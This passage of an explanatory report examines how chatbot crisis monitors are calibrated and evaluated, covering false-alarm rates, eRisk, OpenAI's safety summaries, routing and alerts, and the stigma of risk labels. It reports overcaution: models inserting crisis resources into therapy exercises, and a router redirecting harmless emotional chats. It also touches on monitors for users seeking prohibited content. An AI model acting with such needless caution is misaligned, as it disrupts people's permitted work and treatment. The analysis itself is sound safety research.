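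The threshold was even less stable. The researchers expanded the collection to five types of harm and ran both versions on 1,000 ordinary chats that users had shared online. With thresholds chosen on the artificial conversations, standard CRA-Net flagged 80% of the ordinary chats and the other version flagged all of them. The researchers then used the ordinary chats to reset the second version's threshold, raising it from 0.476 to 0.492. At the new threshold, it flagged none of those chats and still caught every harmful test conversation. Such a small gap between flagging every chat and flagging none could easily disappear with a new group of users, and the researchers tested for false alarms on the same chats they had used to reset the threshold.

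CRA-Net did better than might be expected on 972 conversations written by people, each with three user messages, reaching an AUC of 0.92. But with the threshold from the artificial data, it caught only 21% of the harmful conversations, with false alarms in 2% of the harmless ones. It could still rank conversations by risk, but the threshold from one collection did not work well on the other. It also did poorly on types of harm that were missing from its training data. When the researchers trained it on four types and tested it on the fifth, the AUC averaged 0.63.

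For conversations with eight user messages, having a model read the whole transcript is probably better than adding up scores across turns. GPT-4o-mini got perfect results this way. But the computation needed for rereading grows quickly as conversations get longer, and the perfect results may not carry over to real conversations. Llama Guard 3 also read full transcripts, and its AUC fell from 0.996 on the artificial conversations to 0.695 on those written by people.

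These tests concern users trying to get prohibited material, not people who are becoming unwell. But they are a useful warning about method, because the same monitor gave very different results when only the phrasing or source of the conversations changed.

### Setting the false-alarm rate in advance

A developer can work out which threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, instead of choosing one by judgement. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) with a simple monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. This is the "highest so far" rule with the scale reversed.

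To set the threshold, the developer runs the monitor on safe conversations that were not used to build it. If it would falsely flag *m* of *n* conversations at some threshold, that threshold is acceptable when:

(*m* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen false-alarm rate

With 199 safe conversations and a target of 5%, the monitor may flag up to nine of them. The calculation adds 1 to both the number flagged and the total, giving 10 ÷ 200, or 5%, to allow for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. With 19 conversations the monitor may flag none, and with fewer than 19 no threshold can meet the target. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples. A stricter version gives the developer a chosen level of confidence in the particular threshold.

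This method counts at most one false alarm per conversation, however many times the monitor could have fired. It therefore accounts for both length and dependence between turns, as long as future conversations resemble the sample. A threshold set on ten-turn chats would carry no guarantee for a 500-turn chat. The method can limit missed cases instead of false alarms, but a low miss rate usually means more false alarms.

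A more elaborate monitor in the study keeps a running likelihood ratio:

*M*ₜ = probability of the scores so far if the conversation is unsafe ÷ their probability if it is safe

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If the probabilities are right, a safe conversation has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even though a longer conversation has more chances to trigger an alarm. This limit would also hold when turns depend on each other, because the formula uses the probability of the whole sequence instead of treating each turn as independent evidence. In practice, the program has to estimate those probabilities. On mathematics problems solved by one of two language models, this monitor exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at targets of 5% and 10%.

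Schirmer and colleagues also tested the monitors on conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot produce harmful content. At each turn, Llama Guard read the conversation so far and gave it a safety score. All the monitors kept false alarms within the target rate, but they caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations at every target rate tested. A less strict version of the likelihood-ratio monitor caught the most, while the simple threshold raised alarms earlier. On a different dataset, with a classifier trained for that material, the simple threshold caught nearly all the harmful examples.

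The researchers measured delay as the fraction of a conversation that had passed when a correct alarm came. This measure leaves out conversations the monitor missed, so a monitor can look fast by catching only the obvious cases. The fraction also depends on the conversation's total length, which nobody knows until it ends.

A mathematics test in the same paper is relevant to GAUGE, which relies on a model's own word probabilities. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when they used a separate checking model, but only about half when they used the solving model's own word probabilities. The two tasks are very different, but the result suggests that a score that takes almost no extra computation may miss many more cases.

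### Early detection from people's posts

Researchers have worked on a similar problem with social media posts since 2017, when eRisk began as a yearly competition in detecting mental health and other personal risks. The 2026 edition was the tenth, according to eRisk's *Call for Participation*. In its early-detection task, a server releases, one at a time, the Reddit discussions a user took part in. After each discussion, the competing program either raises an alarm for depression, which it cannot retract, or waits for more.

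Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, explain the two measures that penalise delay. The older one, ERDE, gives every user a cost. In the version that Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, describes, missing a depressed user costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.1296, so one miss is as bad as about eight false alarms. A correct alarm after *n* discussions costs:

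1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *e*ⁿ⁻⁵⁰)

The newer measure, latency-weighted F1, starts from F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a single score from 0 to 1. It then multiplies F1 by a speed factor, which is 1 minus the median penalty for correct alarms. The penalty after *n* discussions is:

−1 + 2 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−0.0078(*n* − 1)))

| Correct alarm after | Cost under ERDE | Penalty in latency-weighted F1 |
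|---|---|---|
| 8 discussions | Almost 0 | 0.03 |
| 45 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 55 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 142 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

ERDE barely penalizes an alarm after 45 discussions but penalizes one after 55 almost as much as a miss. Parapar and colleagues list this sudden jump among its faults. The newer penalty grows smoothly, but so slowly at first that an alarm after 50 discussions loses only a fifth of its value. That may be reasonable for depression, which can last for months, but in a suicidal crisis a delay of 50 messages could be fatal.

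In 2025, the team HIT-SCIR had the best F1, 0.85, and its median correct alarm came after eight writings. It caught 94% of the 102 depressed users, and its precision of 77% implies about 29 false alarms among the 807 others, or 3.6%. Delay figures mean little without a false-alarm rate. Several entries flagged everyone or nearly everyone, which gave them almost perfect speed and caught every depressed user, but their precision was 11%, the same as the share of depressed users in the test.

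A running score can get worse as evidence accumulates. The organisers also had each program rank users by risk as it read more of their writings. After one writing per user, nine of one team's ten highest-ranked users were depressed, but after 1,000 writings, none of its top ten were. The overview doesn't explain this decline. A longer history doesn't have to make the ranking worse, since HIT-SCIR's top ten contained only depressed users throughout.

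Among the ten teams that completed the 2026 task, Chiu reports a best F1 of 0.83, with a median alarm after nine discussions. The users were different, so this doesn't show a decline since 2025. Chiu's own entry is more informative about adding up evidence. It kept a running average of everything a user had written, converted this into a probability of depression, and raised an alarm only after three confident rounds in a row.

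The rule of three changed the number of false alarms in Chiu's validation data too little to show that it helps, although it sounds like good protection against a single emotional post. Among the 179 users, it reduced false alarms from 17 to 16, and requiring two rounds in a row gave 18. In a version of the program that also read other people's posts, the rule raised false alarms from 15 to 16.

Nine users without depression had probabilities above 0.97 when the alarm came, in every version of the program. They wrote with sympathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. Waiting for two more rounds didn't correct the mistake because they kept writing in the same way. Three depressed users never scored above 0.30 in hundreds of rounds, so any rule for combining the scores that caught them would also have flagged many other people.

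Chiu also tried keeping only the posts that resembled symptoms of depression, which raised the ERDE error from 0.027 to 0.055. The filter made the sympathetic writers look more depressed and removed ordinary-looking posts that revealed some users' depression. A chat monitor that saved only alarming messages could have the same problems.

eRisk labels a person, not a moment. The depressed users' discussions in the 2025 test spanned more than four and a half years on average, and nothing in the task marks when each person's condition worsened. An alarm after eight discussions may show that the program recognised a person who was already depressed when the record began. Length is also a clue in these data, since depressed users in Chiu's training set had written about 2.6 times as many words as the others at the same point.

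The 2026 edition included a task closer to a chatbot conversation, in which programs interviewed simulated people and estimated how depressed they were. This task also had measures that adjusted for delay. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes an entry that averaged 11.5 messages per interview, and suggests that stopping sooner could have improved the entry's rank on those measures.

The shared task at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, deals more directly with change. Its last two editions trace how people's mental states develop over a series of social media posts (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*; Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026). One part of the 2026 task was to find "moments of change". Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, had three language models vote on the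 main mental state in each post, then trained a classifier on the results to predict those moments. They came first in one part of the labelling and fourth in finding the changes.

Tests of warning states need human labels for the point at which each conversation began to go wrong, as in CLPsych's moments of change, and scoring that penalises late alarms, as in eRisk. The penalty should also increase with the danger, so that a ten-message delay is penalised more in a suicidal crisis than in a growing fascination with physics.

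### Carrying evidence to the next conversation

A running score that resets to zero in every new conversation would miss a decline spread over several weeks. The simplest remedy is to save the score and let it shrink with time. If the score halved every week, a CUSUM total of 1.2 would fall to 0.6 after seven days, still enough for a first warning, and to 0.3 after fourteen. But the score doesn't record what caused the concern. If someone mentioned a plan to take an overdose on Monday and asks about a medicine's dosage on Thursday, a total of 1.0 would signal the chatbot to be careful but wouldn't include the reason the question might be dangerous.

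OpenAI stores text instead. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and which are separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a growing delusion or dependence would apparently fall outside it unless it led to one of those dangers.

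OpenAI reported these gains in its own tests, which imitated high-risk conversations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Safe responses improved by 50% | Improved by 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | Improved by 39% | Improved by 52% |

The gains within one conversation come from changes to ChatGPT's training and policies, which taught it to connect a later request with earlier warning signs. The gains across conversations also involve the summaries. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. If "50%" means a relative gain, safe responses in these tests could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, leaving a failure rate of 70% or 10%.

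The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that 83.5% scored 5 and 16.5% got the lowest score. OpenAI did not give the distribution or examples of the errors, which could range from a wrong date to a suicide plan that the user never mentioned.

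Factual errors matter more in a stored summary than in a score for one turn. A misread message affects one score, which later messages can outweigh. But if the program writes the mistake into a summary, ChatGPT may treat it as fact in every relevant conversation until the summary expires. OpenAI did not explain whether users can see, correct or delete these summaries.

The company also didn't report how often the system creates a summary for someone who was never at risk. It did report that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries do little harm to everyday chats. But that comparison doesn't measure how often ChatGPT became cautious without good reason, because a few wrong refusals might barely change an average over many conversations.

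OpenAI did not publish how long it keeps summaries or the rules for creating them, and both affect what kind of decline the system can detect. If the system writes a summary only after a clear warning sign, it can connect Monday's suicidal message with Thursday's question about medicine, but it would keep nothing from twenty conversations that were each only slightly worrying. A saved running score could record that slow build-up, while the summaries describe any serious events. OpenAI has not said whether it keeps such a score.

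## False alarms and what they cost

Few people who use a chatbot in a given week are in crisis, so even an accurate monitor can have a low positive predictive value (PPV). The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line counts the true alarms, and the bottom line counts all the alarms.

The best-known base rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October.

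| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including milder or implicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The first two rows therefore represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, with some overlap.

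These estimates depend on detection software that makes mistakes. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in method can change the results considerably. If the software wrongly counted one unaffected user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15%. It also misses some cases, which lowers the estimate.

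### The PPV among ordinary users

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 users, of whom 150 (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning. In Sword Health's test, the safety layer had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 per conversation. The table applies those figures, then repeats the calculation with higher specificity. The last column covers psychosis or mania, at a base rate of 0.07%.

| Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | PPV | PPV for psychosis or mania |
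|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 138 | 14,978 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 138 | 999 | 12% | 6% |
| 0.999 | 138 | 100 | 58% | 39% |

At a specificity of 0.85, the monitor raises about 109 false alarms for every true one. For half of its alarms about suicidal planning to be true, it would need a specificity of almost 0.9986.

This is only an illustration, because the accuracy figures come from synthetic conversations and the base rate comes from real users. The units also differ, since Sword Health measured accuracy per conversation and OpenAI counted users per week. If someone has five conversations in a week and each has an independent 15% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 56%.

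Other differences make the example too pessimistic. Sword Health built even its safe conversations from posts about mental health, which are much more likely to cause a false alarm than a request for a recipe. The false alarms in those conversations were also all for harm to others, so the specificity for self-harm alone was probably higher than 0.85. But none of the 136 safe conversations caused a false self-harm alarm, and with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would give a PPV of about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that specificity is at least 0.999, a developer would need about 3,000 safe conversations without a single false alarm.

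### What a second check adds

An intermediate warning state can raise the PPV by selecting a smaller group for a second check, much as referral does for psychiatric clinics. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 127 of the 138 true alarms (92%) and 2,247 of the 14,978 false ones (15%). The PPV rises from 0.9% to about 5%, but the monitor misses 11 more of the people it was meant to find.

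A third independent check would raise the PPV to 26%. But checks on the same text are rarely independent, because whatever caused a false alarm in the first can cause another in the second.

Sword Health's second model removed 84% of the false alarms on prompts written to test AI safety, about as many as an independent check would, but only 21% on Reddit posts about mental health. The 21% figure is less certain. The table applies both results to the 100,000 users.

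| Second check | True alarms left | False alarms left | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 14,978 | 0.9% |
| Independent, same accuracy | 127 | 2,247 | 5.3% |
| As effective as on the safety prompts | 136 | 2,396 | 5.4% |
| As effective as on the Reddit posts | 137 | 11,782 | 1.1% |

If the Reddit result is typical of distressed users, the second check hardly improves the PPV.

A model from another company might make different mistakes, but its judgments aren't necessarily right. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies judge chatbot replies to therapy patients in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, and report 71% disagreement on whether a situation called for a crisis response. When two models disagree about that, at least one is wrong, and a developer needs outside evidence to tell which.

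A second check is more useful when it adds information, such as the user's answer to a direct question or messages from another day. Waiting alone may not prevent many false alarms, since the eRisk entry that required three confident results in a row had almost as many as before.

### Crisis messages in the middle of therapy

Offering a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it can interfere with treatment. Suhas and colleagues tested one such situation, prolonged exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until they learn that they can bear it. A therapist who interrupts to calm the patient can reinforce the avoidance that the treatment is meant to overcome.

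The researchers gave four models 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions. In one, a patient recalls sitting frozen in a car after a crash, facing oncoming traffic. The reference reply only asks for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the patient to feel their feet on the floor, assured the patient they were safe, and suggested emergency services or a crisis line if they couldn't cope.

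The judges flagged models 274 times for adding crisis resources to an exercise where they didn't belong: 139 for Gemini, 83 for Qwen 3.5 122B, 50 for GPT-OSS-20B and two for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three judges rated each reply, and the total appears to count their verdicts separately, so it probably covers fewer than 274 replies. The models still differ widely, which suggests that developers can reduce these false alarms without giving up crisis messages altogether.

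In 49 cases, Gemini responded to a memory as if it were happening now. When a patient described a past hostage situation, its advice was to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. The study's triage program had put the same moment in its highest risk category, which was meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Both programs apparently reacted to the danger in the story without accounting for the setting, a therapist's office.

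Suhas and colleagues also tested 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model helps someone question an unhelpful thought. Safety messages were very rare. The researchers then added a mention of self-harm or similar distress to 29 exercises on everyday subjects such as housework and sleep. Judges found a safety message in 31% of Sonnet's replies, up from 0.7%. GPT-OSS-20B completed 71% of the exercises, down from 92%. Qwen and Gemini responded as before.

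The researchers' treatment of Sonnet's safety messages as interference is debatable. A therapist who hears that a client is thinking of self-harm would usually ask about it, even during an exercise about housework. The exposure results are clearer examples of false alarms, but all the judges were language models, and they agreed only weakly on whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate. The study also had no comparison with models that lacked safety training, so it can't establish that this training caused the interruptions.

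### Users moved to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could switch ChatGPT users to a different model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch could happen when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router worked one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

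TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying customers were furious because they had chosen one model and were getting answers from another. The technology news site The Decoder reported on one user's technical review, which found that the router often redirected harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's own personality. OpenAI had first described routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", so the trigger had become much broader.

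The complaints continued when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, where many of the more than 1,200 comments were about the router. Users said it had reacted to romantic language, complaints about work and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Some neurodivergent users and people under stress said the changes made it harder to use ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or get through the day. The Decoder cautions that these were unusually engaged users, so the comments don't show how most people felt.

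They also don't give a false-alarm rate. If OpenAI meant the router to be triggered by any emotional topic, it was working as designed when it rerouted someone venting about work. The error was then in the definition of what should trigger rerouting, and a more accurate classifier would not have fixed it. Even a mild response can do harm if it affects many people who don't want it. Some may stop mentioning how they feel, or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards, which would make the monitor less likely to detect a real crisis.

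### Alerts to relatives and the police

An alert to a relative affects fewer people but is hard to take back. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said the company would notify parents if software and then human reviewers found signs that a teenager was in acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be wrong but preferred that to staying silent. Adults can name a person to receive similar alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says these alerts leave out the conversation and may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

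Leaving the conversation out of an alert protects privacy but makes a false alarm harder to correct. A parent who learns only that self-harm came up can't tell whether their child was planning suicide or writing an essay about a novel. The child has to explain, and may be less willing to confide in anyone afterwards.

Contacting the police is a more serious step. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached. For threats against other people, a human reviewer can report the user to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Users may also lose access to OpenAI's services if the company believes they are planning violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

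OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about 15 a week, so the company evidently refers very few of its users. It gave no breakdown, and nobody outside the company can calculate the PPV without knowing how many of those people were dangerous. Sword Health's flags were least reliable for threats.

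### Reviewers' time

Human review can prevent some of these mistakes, but only if there are enough reviewers. Suppose each one spends five minutes on a flagged user and works 35 hours a week, which is enough for 420 users. With 800 million weekly users, the earlier example would require:

| Specificity | Users flagged per week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 121 million | 288,000 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 million | 21,600 |
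| 0.999 | 1.9 million | 4,500 |
| 1 (no false alarms) | 1.1 million | 2,600 |

Even with no false alarms, the company would need thousands of people to review every user who showed signs of suicidal planning. It therefore has to send reviewers a much narrower group, so many real cases will get only an automatic response.

A shortage of reviewers also delays help for the cases they do see. If a team can read 1,000 conversations a day but receives 1,200, it will be six days behind after a month. OpenAI aims to review possible Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Every false alarm that reaches a reviewer also exposes a private conversation to a stranger, and one worker in the story used to feel as if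 she read people's diaries for a living.

### Earlier attempts to predict or detect suicide

Facebook faced similar problems before chatbots became popular. In 2017, it began using software in most countries outside the European Union to find posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, explained in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) that the software also looked at friends' comments, such as someone asking whether the person was OK. Those comments gave the software evidence beyond the post itself, which isn't available in a private chatbot conversation because friends can't comment on it.

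Trained reviewers at Facebook decided whether to offer help or contact emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. This shows that a large platform can connect automatic detection to emergency services. But the count doesn't show how many of them were in danger, how many visits did harm, or how many people the software missed.

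*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models from 17 studies, covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, yet most had a PPV of 1% or less for death by suicide, meaning that at least 99% of their alarms were false.

*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled the results of 70 studies of risk scales. Of the people rated high risk, 5.5% died by suicide and 26.3% harmed themselves. Much of this difference arises because self-harm is far more common than suicide. The researchers concluded that no high-risk category was useful enough for deciding who should get treatment.

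These models and scales are meant to predict an event that may be months or years away, which is harder than detecting present danger in a chatbot conversation. The research is therefore more relevant to a company that uses mild signs in today's messages to forecast a death than to one that monitors only for present danger.

### What a missed case costs

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought a job search was the cause. When someone discloses a crisis only to a chatbot, there may be no relative or doctor to notice what the monitor misses.

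Existing alerts may miss many such cases. In October 2026, the campaign group Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's parental alerts fired only twice across 450 test prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings. Some of the prompts may not have called for an alert, so 2 in 450 is not necessarily the system's sensitivity, but with so few alerts, false alarms are unlikely to be the main problem with this feature.

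Even when detection works, OpenAI can't send an alert unless an adult user has nominated a trusted contact and that person has accepted within a week. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that someone already in crisis may struggle to set this up.

A monitor that treats fiction like any other text will keep interrupting novelists with false alarms, but one that ignores fiction will miss a user who describes a real plan through a character. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model versions in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but some still had trouble with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

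### A different threshold for each response

Suppose a higher threshold cut the monitor's sensitivity from 0.92 to 0.60 and raised its specificity from 0.85 to 0.999. Among the 100,000 users, the monitor would miss 48 more people in danger and avoid about 14,880 false alarms, or 310 for each extra miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm does. Few people would leave someone in danger without help to spare 310 others a slightly more cautious reply, but sending the police to those 310 people would be very hard to justify.

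The choice can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in danger, *B* the benefit of responding if they are, and *C* the harm of responding if they are not. Responding does more good than harm on average when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The values below are invented to show how the threshold changes. The middle column gives the number of unnecessary responses whose combined harm would equal the benefit of one justified response.

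| Response | Unnecessary responses that cancel out one justified response | Minimum probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful reply | 500 | 0.2% |
| A direct question about safety | 100 | 1% |
| An alert to a relative | 9 | 10% |
| A police visit | 1 | 50% |

With these values, the first check's PPV of 0.9% would justify a more careful reply, and a second independent check would justify a direct question. Neither would justify alerting a relative. The user's answer could then provide the new evidence needed for a stronger response.

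The rule should use each person's own probability where possible, because the PPV is only an average for everyone the monitor flags. One flagged user may have described a plan while another made a dark joke. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in ten users given a 10% chance of being in danger are in danger. A classifier's score of 0.1 isn't necessarily a 10% chance, especially if half its training examples were dangerous.

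The benefit also depends on whether the response works. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died. If repeating a helpline number does little for someone who has already ignored it many times, *B* is small for the next repetition, however high the monitor's estimated probability of danger. A different response might help much more at the same probability.

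## Stigma and the harm of early labels

Even an accurate label can harm someone if it changes how others treat them or how they see themselves. Psychiatrists argued over this danger when they considered making psychosis risk an official diagnosis.

### The diagnosis that DSM-5 set aside

DSM-5 is the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Early in the manual's preparation, its working group on psychotic disorders proposed a "psychosis risk syndrome" based on research into clinical high risk (CHR). *Values and DSM-5* (Gonçalves, Dantas and Banzato, 2016) describes the dispute that followed. Critics called the proposal premature and confusing, partly because the people it covered already needed treatment for their current symptoms, whether or not they later developed psychosis. The group renamed it "attenuated psychosis syndrome" and presented it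 as a disorder in its own right rather than a risk of later psychosis.

Supporters expected the diagnosis to help people get care and insurance payments, including the many who would never become psychotic but were anxious, depressed or failing at school. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, a large American advocacy organisation, backed it provided that doctors were very slow to prescribe antipsychotic drugs. Allen Frances, who had led work on the previous edition of the DSM, considered it the worst proposal in DSM-5. He predicted that drug companies would exploit it, and that the label would cause needless worry, lower young people's ambitions and expose them to discrimination.

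In reply, the working group cited the arguments that people react mainly to a patient's behaviour, not to the diagnosis, and that an official category could teach doctors that antipsychotics do little for this group. Its chair, William Carpenter, also said he would worry less about harm if safer medicines became available. *What is a mental disorder?* describes a similar change with cholesterol, where doctors lowered the threshold for treatment once statins had proved effective and become cheap. The evidence for treating attenuated psychosis was weaker, and high cholesterol carries much less stigma.

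Alison Yung, who helped write the CHR criteria, and a colleague warned of "diagnostic creep". American insurers require a diagnosis before they pay, so a doctor might give the label to someone who doesn't quite meet the criteria. A chatbot's warning states could also come to include people who don't quite meet their criteria, much as the trigger for OpenAI's router broadened beyond acute distress.

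In the end, the association listed the syndrome among conditions for further study. Its official reason was that the field trials had recruited too few patients to measure whether clinicians agreed on the diagnosis. It took no position on stigma or overtreatment, and Gonçalves and colleagues criticise this omission.

### Shame about the label and shame about the symptoms

Lawrence Yang and his colleagues tested whether the label or the symptoms cause more stigma. In their first study, of 38 people at CHR, stigma about symptoms was more prominent and was associated with depression, while stigma about the label was associated with anxiety. But the participants had attended a clinic for almost a year on average, long enough for treatment to ease their symptoms and some of the shame.

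Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 people aged 12 to 35 at three American clinics for a larger study, *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*. Most had learned of their risk less than a month earlier. The main analysis covered the 113 who said they had been told, or thought, that they were at risk. They answered matching questions about being told of the risk and about their symptoms.

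| Average score (possible range) | About the label | About the symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Shame (3–12) | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Secrecy (0–5) | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Discrimination (5–25) | 9.7 | 10.0 |

The difference in discrimination could easily be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. The researchers then tested whether stigma was linked to self-esteem, quality of life and lost relationships. Nine links remained after they adjusted for the severity of symptoms. Eight involved stigma about symptoms, and in seven of those, more stigma went with a worse outcome. In the eighth, people who kept their symptoms secret were more satisfied with their health. The only link involving the label was that people who felt discriminated against because of it had lower self-esteem.

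These results support the working group's claim, but the comparison was biased in its favour. Participants had lived with their symptoms longer than with the label, and the symptom questions could cover depression and anxiety as well as odd beliefs. The sample also excluded anyone whom the label had frightened away from the clinic. The secrecy scores suggest that the label is itself a burden, since people were more willing to tell others about their symptoms than about their risk.

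### Relief at being told

Some people feel better once a clinician has told them about their risk. In *Emotional and stigma-related experiences relative to being told one is at risk*, Woodberry, Powers and colleagues (2021) interviewed 54 young people before and after that conversation, an average of 19 days apart. Negative feelings about the risk fell, and there was no detectable difference between the 24 people hearing the news for the first time and the 30 who had heard it before.

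Their answers about the experience were more divided. Thirty of the 54 gave only positive answers about what it was like to be told, but 31 gave only negative answers about how it would affect the way they saw themselves or others saw them. About two-thirds thought it better not to tell people, both before and after. One participant said, "Now I have a word for it", but worried about being put in the "crazy category".

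The relief may depend on what people feared beforehand. Of the 24 people who had not been told they were at risk, eight already thought they were. Four of those eight believed they already had psychosis or schizophrenia, so hearing "at risk" was good news for them. A chatbot user who thinks they have made a scientific discovery has no such fear, so the same message could come as a shock or an insult. The study also had no comparison group that waited without being told. Negative feelings fell further when the gap between interviews was longer, so some of the improvement may have come with time.

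Reviews of the wider research don't settle whether labels help or harm. Colizzi, Ruggeri and Lasalvia (2020), in *Should we be concerned about stigma and discrimination in people at risk*, found 15 studies of labelling. Six reported mainly positive effects, six negative and three mixed. This tally is a poor guide to the size of the effects, because some studies measured whether people sought help and others measured whether strangers would avoid them. Mendonça, Fekih-Romdhane and Loch (2024), in *Stigma of ultra-high risk for psychosis*, included only studies that used an established clinical assessment of risk. From 38 studies covering 2,560 people at risk, they still could not tell whether the label does more good than harm.

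Studies in that review show how much reactions vary. In one, only a minority of people at risk found the usual terms stigmatising, and professionals tended to find the terms more stigmatising than patients did. In another, 19% of patients broke off contact with a service, and stigma played a part in about half of those cases, or roughly one patient in ten overall.

Stigma may also make psychosis more likely. Colizzi and colleagues describe two studies, of 170 and 1,044 people at risk, in which those who reported more discrimination, or more stress from stigma, were more likely to develop psychosis later. But suspicion is an early symptom of psychosis, so people who were already getting worse might have perceived more hostility.

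### Other names, and the argument over "AI psychosis"

Experiments with invented patients can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the symptoms. In one, 153 American students read about a withdrawn 18-year-old who sometimes seemed to hear their name in the wind. The symptoms stayed the same, but the researchers randomly varied the diagnosis and the character's race and gender. Mendonça and colleagues report that "high risk of psychosis" drew more rejection than depression or anxiety, and about as much stigma as schizophrenia. Stigma fell when the story added that only about 35% of people at high risk develop psychosis. Each version had only about 30 readers, too few to rule out a real difference between the risk label and schizophrenia.

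Milder descriptions seem to reduce stigma, though not every study isolates the effect of the name. In *Public stigma in China associated with schizophrenia* (2016), 204 people in Hong Kong rated four stories, each about a different condition. "Psychosis-like experiences" drew the least stigma and schizophrenia the most, but readers may have been responding to the behaviour in the stories rather than the names.

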